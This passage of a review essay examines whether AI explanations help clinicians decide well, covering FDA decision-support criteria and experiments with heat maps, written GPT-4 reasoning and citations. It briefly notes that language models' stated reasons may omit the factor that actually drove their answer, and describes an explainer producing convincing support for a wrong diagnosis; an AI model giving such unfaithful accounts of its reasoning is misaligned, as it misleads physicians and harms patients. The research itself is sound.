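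The clinicians also wanted the system's track record in a form they could use. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model will give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a disease than to one without it. One clinician objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance of errors for a particular decision.

A model's AUC does not include the share of its alarms that will be correct, because that share depends on where the developers set the alarm and on how common the disease is. Suppose the alarm catches 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly goes off for 20% of the others. If 50 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the alarm will go off for 45 of them and for 190 healthy patients, so only 45 of the 235 alarms, or about 19%, will be correct. That may be acceptable if the next step is a blood test, but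 not if it is surgery.

Clinicians and AI experts partly disagreed about a system's limits. Some AI experts wanted the software to refuse patients outside the range it was built for. One clinician pointed out that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests, and thought the clinician should judge such cases. On that view, a limit is one reason among others, and the physician may have a better reason to ignore it. But there is a real risk of misuse. Mingels and colleagues describe a tool for estimating the risk that breast cancer would return after treatment, which people had instead used to choose the initial treatment.

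Biological mechanism is not among the four main themes of these interviews, but this is only weak evidence that clinicians do not want it, because the questions were about prediction models and their documentation. The sample was also small, and the participants were probably keen on the subject. Eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and all eight worked in specialist centres.

Other studies asked about advice for particular patients. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions, 9 of 20 participants said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if the tool explained its rationale, especially if the advice was unfamiliar. One of them, considering a patient who was taking aspirin and needed an antidepressant, wanted to see whether the risk of bleeding from adding sertraline outweighed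 the risks of weight gain or higher blood pressure. Answering that would require the tool to compare its recommendation with the alternatives it rejected. More participants, 16 of the 20, insisted on a simple interface that worked with their existing records.

Clinicians do not want explanations for everything. A nurse in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for explanations when a system assigned a bed than when it distinguished pneumonia from chronic lung disease. Another nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Clancey had found a similar difference between students and practising physicians.

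*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a method much like Swartout's. The developers of a system that estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from video left out explanations at first to see what clinicians would ask. They expected questions about the system's inner workings, but the clinicians wanted to know which parts of the infant's video had raised the risk, so that they could watch those parts again and judge them using their own expertise. One clinician explained that she would be accountable for the final decision.

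An explanation that lists familiar factors may reassure a physician even when the advice is wrong. Clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) said that explanations of individual cases increased their trust, particularly when the explanations matched what they already knew. They also found some of the charts confusing and too slow to read in a busy clinic. An explanation is most informative when it mentions something the physician had missed or leaves out something that obviously matters.

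### Showing the evidence

Some researchers have tried to present published evidence alongside the advice. Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, worked with models that predicted chronic kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes. The software answered questions about a prediction with passages from the American Diabetes Association's guidelines. When a panel of clinicians discussed a prototype, two of the four themes that emerged were connections to the patient's data and to outside medical knowledge.

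However, a guideline passage can be sound even if it did not influence the prediction. Suppose a model rates a patient as high risk because of the hospital where the data came from, and the display adds a correct passage about blood sugar and kidneys. The physician would have good evidence for a general claim but a false impression of why the model rated this patient as high risk. The display should distinguish evidence for the medical claim from the reasons for the prediction, as a reconstructed explanation should.

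The 32 clinicians surveyed in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), most of them nurses, emphasised a different kind of evidence, namely similar past patients. Such cases are vivid and easy to compare with the current patient, but a handful of cases is much weaker evidence than a trial. If a program shows five similar patients who recovered on a drug, the physician cannot tell how many would have recovered without it.

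Physicians themselves often give only part of an argument. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, examined explanations in 12 medical dialogues, some between doctors and patients and some between anaesthetists. The doctors usually gave their reasons without being asked. One suggested a new antidepressant because the patient had taken the current one for over two months, at an increased dose, with no effect. The doctor stated these findings about the patient but not the general rule that connects them to the advice, that an antidepressant should have started to work by then.

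Most listeners can supply that rule, and the explanation is better for being short. In another dialogue, a doctor recommended a chest X-ray because the patient's blood oxygen was 93%, when one would expect at least 95%. The patient could not supply the missing rule and asked what a low level might be a sign of. Berman designed a program that similarly leaves out steps, and reports that orthopaedic surgeons in a design workshop found its explanations informative and interpreted them correctly. The dialogues are not a representative sample, partly because Berman found some of them by searching for the word "why".

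### The legal test in the United States

In the United States, a physician's ability to check a program's reasons affects how the law treats the program. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software has to meet four criteria:

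- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

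A program that fails one of these counts as a device and can come under the agency's oversight, but failing does not make it illegal. The guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built it, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected. These recommendations cover most of the six kinds of reason, but not a causal mechanism, so a purely statistical program could meet the criterion, as London would presumably want.

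FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. One acceptable program ranks cancer drugs by the results of published studies. It gives the physician the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that most closely match the patient. A similar program for depression is unacceptable because it neither provides the full reports nor identifies the closest studies. A third program, trained on 100,000 cases, suggests what to do after a mammogram. It is unacceptable because it does not properly disclose what it takes from the patient's record, whether the training cases were representative, or which factors most influenced its suggestions.

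A rule trace alone would not meet these recommendations. It would show how MYCIN had applied its rules to the patient, which the FDA considers helpful, but not where the rules came from or how well they had performed. Yu's paragraph on burns, which cited a five-year study, came closer to what the agency recommends.

MYCIN might also have failed because its advice was urgent. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against an otherwise qualifying program that recommends a specific antibiotic on the basis of symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, which sounds a lot like MYCIN. But FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasons. MYCIN advised on severe infections that could not wait for the laboratory. If FDA judged those decisions to be critical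 and time-sensitive, better explanations would not have helped. The National Law Review warns that the term could cover many areas of health care.

Developers have found the criterion difficult. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 version of the guidance seemed to set disclosure requirements that were "virtually impossible to meet", and it was unclear how much proprietary information companies had to reveal. Under the 2026 version, developers should still give an adequate account of proprietary software, but avoid overloading the reader by putting the most important information first and making the rest available on request. Participants in the Dutch interviews also wanted information presented this way.

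Language models pose a particular problem for a test of this kind because a model can easily list the factors behind its advice, but the experiments with planted hints show that the list may omit the one that mattered. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software lets physicians do, and they may not do it. FDA recognises this danger as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, and notes that some developers may need to test their software with users. But even if a cancer program provided every study the agency asks for, a busy physician could still prescribe the first drug on the list without opening any of them.

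## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A physician who prescribes the first drug on a list without reading the studies may still choose the right one, so explanations help patients only if they lead physicians to follow good advice more often or bad advice less often. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can make physicians accept more advice without bringing them closer to this goal, because it may be just as convincing when the system is wrong.

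Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a system advises on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them.

| Invented example | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | All advice accepted | Appropriate decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 70 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Informative explanation | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

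The last column shows the number of appropriate decisions, in which physicians accept right advice or reject wrong advice. Without an explanation, they accept 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. With the persuasive explanation, they accept 90% of both, so they are no better at telling good advice from bad. They still make 12 more appropriate decisions because the system is usually right.

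More generally, suppose an explanation raises acceptance by the same proportion d for right and wrong advice, and the system is right in a proportion p of cases. The proportion of appropriate decisions then changes by

d × p − d × (1 − p) = d(2p − 1).

In the invented example, this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the system were right about only 40 patients in 100, the same explanation would lead to four fewer appropriate decisions. A study that reports only acceptance, or only average accuracy, can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look useful. Studies have to report the results for wrong advice separately. Counting mistakes may also understate the harm, if one of the four extra mistakes kills a patient.

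### Two experiments from the 1990s

The 1979 evaluation of MYCIN did not test the program's explanations. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) made the comparison needed to test Clancey's and Swartout's arguments. Twenty practising auditors evaluated an expert system's output in a laboratory, with three kinds of explanation: a trace of the reasoning, a justification for it, and an account of the system's strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification changed the auditors' attitudes to the system the most.

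This supports the view that users want the reasons for a rule more than a report that the program applied it. But the experiment measured what the auditors believed, and a justification that persuades people of a right conclusion may also persuade them of a wrong one. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Much of medicine fits that description. However, when decisions are hard to verify, it is also hard to measure whether users accepted the right advice.

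Suermondt and Cooper published a study closer to medicine in 1993. Their program, INSITE, explained the conclusions of a belief network that diagnosed problems during anaesthesia. Heckerman and Shortliffe preferred this kind of probabilistic model to certainty factors. People who saw INSITE's explanations made more accurate diagnoses than people who used the same network without them. They were also more confident in their conclusions and more critical of the network, which suggests that the explanations did more than persuade them to accept its conclusions.

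These two experiments are the most relevant to MYCIN. Ye and Johnson tested a trace directly, although their subjects were not physicians. INSITE explained the network's own inferences, but in terms of probabilities instead of rules.

### Deliberately biased advice

A 2023 study in *JAMA* by Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice on a larger scale. The researchers asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians saw predictions, some from an accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw explanations, which were images marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

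Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but that 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises the result by saying that the visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

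The images were supposed to help clinicians notice when a model was relying on the wrong thing, but in this study they did little to protect clinicians from such models. The study tested only marked images, however, and a clinician might find it easier to object to a sentence than to a coloured patch on an X-ray.

### Images and lists of factors

Later studies of visual explanations have mostly found that improvements in clinicians' decisions come from the model's prediction rather than the explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images in three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heat maps and showed parts of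 earlier images that the model had treated as similar.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, a change too small to distinguish from chance with ten people. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which they defined as relying on the model when its estimate was better than the clinician's and not relying on it when its estimate was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. The clinicians' confidence did rise slightly but significantly.

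Some clinicians changed far more than these averages suggest. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, but those who later called the explanations helpful tended to have improved. The clinicians may have relied on the model more readily because they did not usually estimate a fetus's age by eye.

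*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports a similar result from an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Only the first improvement was statistically significant.

Other studies found more favourable results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that dermatologists distinguished melanomas from harmless moles more accurately with explanations based on features they themselves look for than with the AI's classification alone. But in the main study, 50 dermatologists saw the images first with the classification alone and then again with explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time. *Human-AI Collaboration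 in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes another experiment that mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who received explanations did better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones.

Studies that measure only acceptance are harder to interpret. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice, which came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with an explanation in clinical terms. SHAP assigns each input, such as a blood test result, a share of the prediction. The clinicians accepted more of the advice when it came with the clinical explanation than in the other two forms. This is useful to designers, but the persuasive explanation in the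 invented table would also increase acceptance.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) gave 28 healthcare professionals AI advice about breast cancer with varying amounts of explanation. High confidence scores greatly increased their trust, but also led them to rely on the system too much and made their diagnoses less accurate. MYCIN's certainty factors could conceivably have had the same effect.

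### Written reasoning

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which physicians may find easier to challenge than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test with specialists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing each answer without a list of options.

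| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

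(The ranges are there because Spitzer and colleagues give separate figures for sound and faulty explanations.)

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, 7.2 points ahead of those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot GPT-4's mistakes. The last column supports this only in part, because radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who received almost no explanation.

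Part of the improvement came from GPT-4 being more accurate when asked to reason step by step, which gave it one more correct case out of 20. Since radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, that one case could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the difference was no longer significant. This comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could have made the most difference, so it does not rule out a benefit from the reasoning.

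The results also give some reason to doubt that the radiologists checked the steps. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if the reasoning contained a mistake. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the text.

The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that physicians often ask which alternatives a system considered. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The list also gave only a short reason for each diagnosis, and a physician who wants to know why a system rejected an alternative needs more than its rank.

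*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage for written explanations. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Every physician saw a model's prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing more, while others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The predictions were right about 79% of the time.

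Without help, the physicians got the first diagnosis right in only 11.5% of cases. The plain prediction raised their accuracy by about 26 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by about 18. The 8-point difference was not significant, with a confidence interval running from 21 points worse with the written explanation to 4 points better. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, in *MIT News*, presented this as a finding that clinicians do best with no explanation, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

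Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw, but this is weak evidence that the physicians resisted wrong advice. They were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another would not change it. A task that the physicians could usually do alone would have been a better test of whether wrong advice misled them.

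Written explanations did help physicians judge their own answers. Physicians who read them had confidence that matched their accuracy more closely than when they worked without AI, even when the prediction was wrong. A physician who knows that an answer is doubtful can order another test or ask a dermatologist, so this could matter in a clinic even though it did not raise the score.

### Citations

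A citation seems the easiest kind of reason to check, because the physician can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with CORA, a system that answers questions using passages it finds in dermatology guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it used, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and decided whether to change their own.

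The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table separates the cases in which a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physician thought a passage supported CORA | Physician thought no passage did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: changed to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
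| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought they saw support, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians mistook passages on the right subject for passages that established the answer. For instance, a passage may discuss rosacea, the disease in the question, without showing which type the patient has.

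The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already inclined to accept the answer might have read the passage more generously, so their ratings could be as much a result of being persuaded as a cause of it. The experiment also had no group that received CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show how much of the 12-point improvement came from the citations, the answers, or thinking about the question twice.

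Even so, the result bears on the FDA's idea that physicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. The physicians in this study reviewed it passage by passage, and some still concluded that the evidence supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues also cite research in which citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when researchers had chosen the citations at random. Those participants were not experts, but their responses show that a citation may reassure a reader even if it contains little support for the answer.

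### What these results mean for rule traces

None of these recent experiments showed clinicians the rules that a program had used. Heat maps and SHAP charts, like a trace, are meant to show what influenced the model, but they contain no rule that a physician could dispute. Written reasoning reads more like a trace but may not show how the model reached its answer. Of these explanations, citations are the most similar to Yu's paragraph on burns.

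These experiments also did not test whether a trace helps physicians find errors in the input, such as a wrongly entered Gram stain. To test this, researchers would have to plant errors in the patient's data and compare how many physicians caught them with and without the trace. The experiments here instead varied or recorded whether the advice was correct. Their poor results for heat maps are therefore weak evidence against displaying rules, and their better results for written reasoning are equally weak evidence for it.

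### Whether the physician can check the explanation

An explanation can expose a mistake only if it mentions something the physician can verify. When a written explanation names a feature of a scan, a radiologist can look for it. A heat map marks a region but, as Nicolson and colleagues point out, does not show what the model found there. A physician who examines the region may still not know what to look for.

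How a system produces its explanations also matters. In the dermatology experiment, one model made the diagnosis and a language model then explained it. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the second described the mole in terms of the usual signs of melanoma, such as mismatched halves, though some of these signs were only partly present or hard to see. A system that must justify whatever diagnosis it receives will tend to produce some support for it, and its explanations may be most persuasive in ambiguous cases, when a warning would be most useful.

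Physicians may also not look at an explanation when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues followed the eye movements of 19 intensive care physicians as they received safe and unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward. The physicians looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, but not noticeably longer at the accompanying explanations. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and relied on their own knowledge.

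### Expertise

A physician who already has a diagnosis in mind can compare an explanation with it, while someone without one may use the explanation to form an opinion. Xu and colleagues saw this difference in a separate test of 623 people with no medical training, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. When the model was right, its prediction raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 points without one. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without it. People followed the advice more closely when it was explained, whether it was right or wrong, as with the persuasive explanation in the invented table.

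The task was much easier than the physicians', so the two groups are not directly comparable. For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same cases as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

Bad advice can mislead even experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions came without explanations, so the study shows how large a problem explanations would have to solve.

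The people who gain most from explanations may also be the most easily misled by them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited from explanations but experts did not significantly. This fits Clancey's experience with students. But a student who does not already know the reason for a rule is also less likely to notice a false explanation.

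### Time and the order of events

Most of these experiments gave clinicians more time, and more encouragement to read, than a hospital would. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit. CORA's users had to rate every passage before they could continue, so they could not skip the evidence as a busy physician might. Some of the studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported too much reliance on AI, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or when clinicians were short of time. An explanation that helps in an experiment may therefore help less in a clinic, where clinicians don't have to open it.

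Whether physicians commit to an answer before seeing the advice may also matter. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they gave right answers only when the model was right. With written explanations, the proportion of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice first than when they had to make a diagnosis first. This measure is crude because a physician who could not diagnose the difficult cases alone would count as deferential even without trusting the model. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy. Still, asking for the physician's own answer first takes little effort, and critiquing programs such as ATTENDING already did something similar.

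### How often the system is wrong

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that whether the AI was correct and what clinicians thought of AI beforehand affected results more consistently than explanations did. The formula for the invented table shows why an explanation can be judged helpful or harmful depending on the system's error rate. In most of the experiments with language models and skin images, the system was right about 80% of the time or more, so anything that made physicians more likely to follow its advice would have tended to raise their average score.

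Clinicians' diagnoses can also match wrong advice by coincidence, because they sometimes make the same mistake themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, physicians' first diagnosis matched an AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden from them. The difference was not statistically significant. The hidden suggestions could not have influenced the physicians, so the AI probably did not cause all 29 mistakes in the first group. Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice need the same caution, since some radiologists would have reached GPT-4's wrong diagnosis by themselves.

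More accurate systems will make this research harder because they give less wrong advice to study. GPT-4 and the model behind CORA are far less capable than the best systems of late 2026, and even so, Chanda and colleagues had only 48 decisions in which a physician who was right faced advice that was wrong. With a system that made half as many mistakes, the same experiment would have produced about 24. Physicians would also get less practice at rejecting bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and an accurate system would build the same trust in a hospital without anyone planning it.
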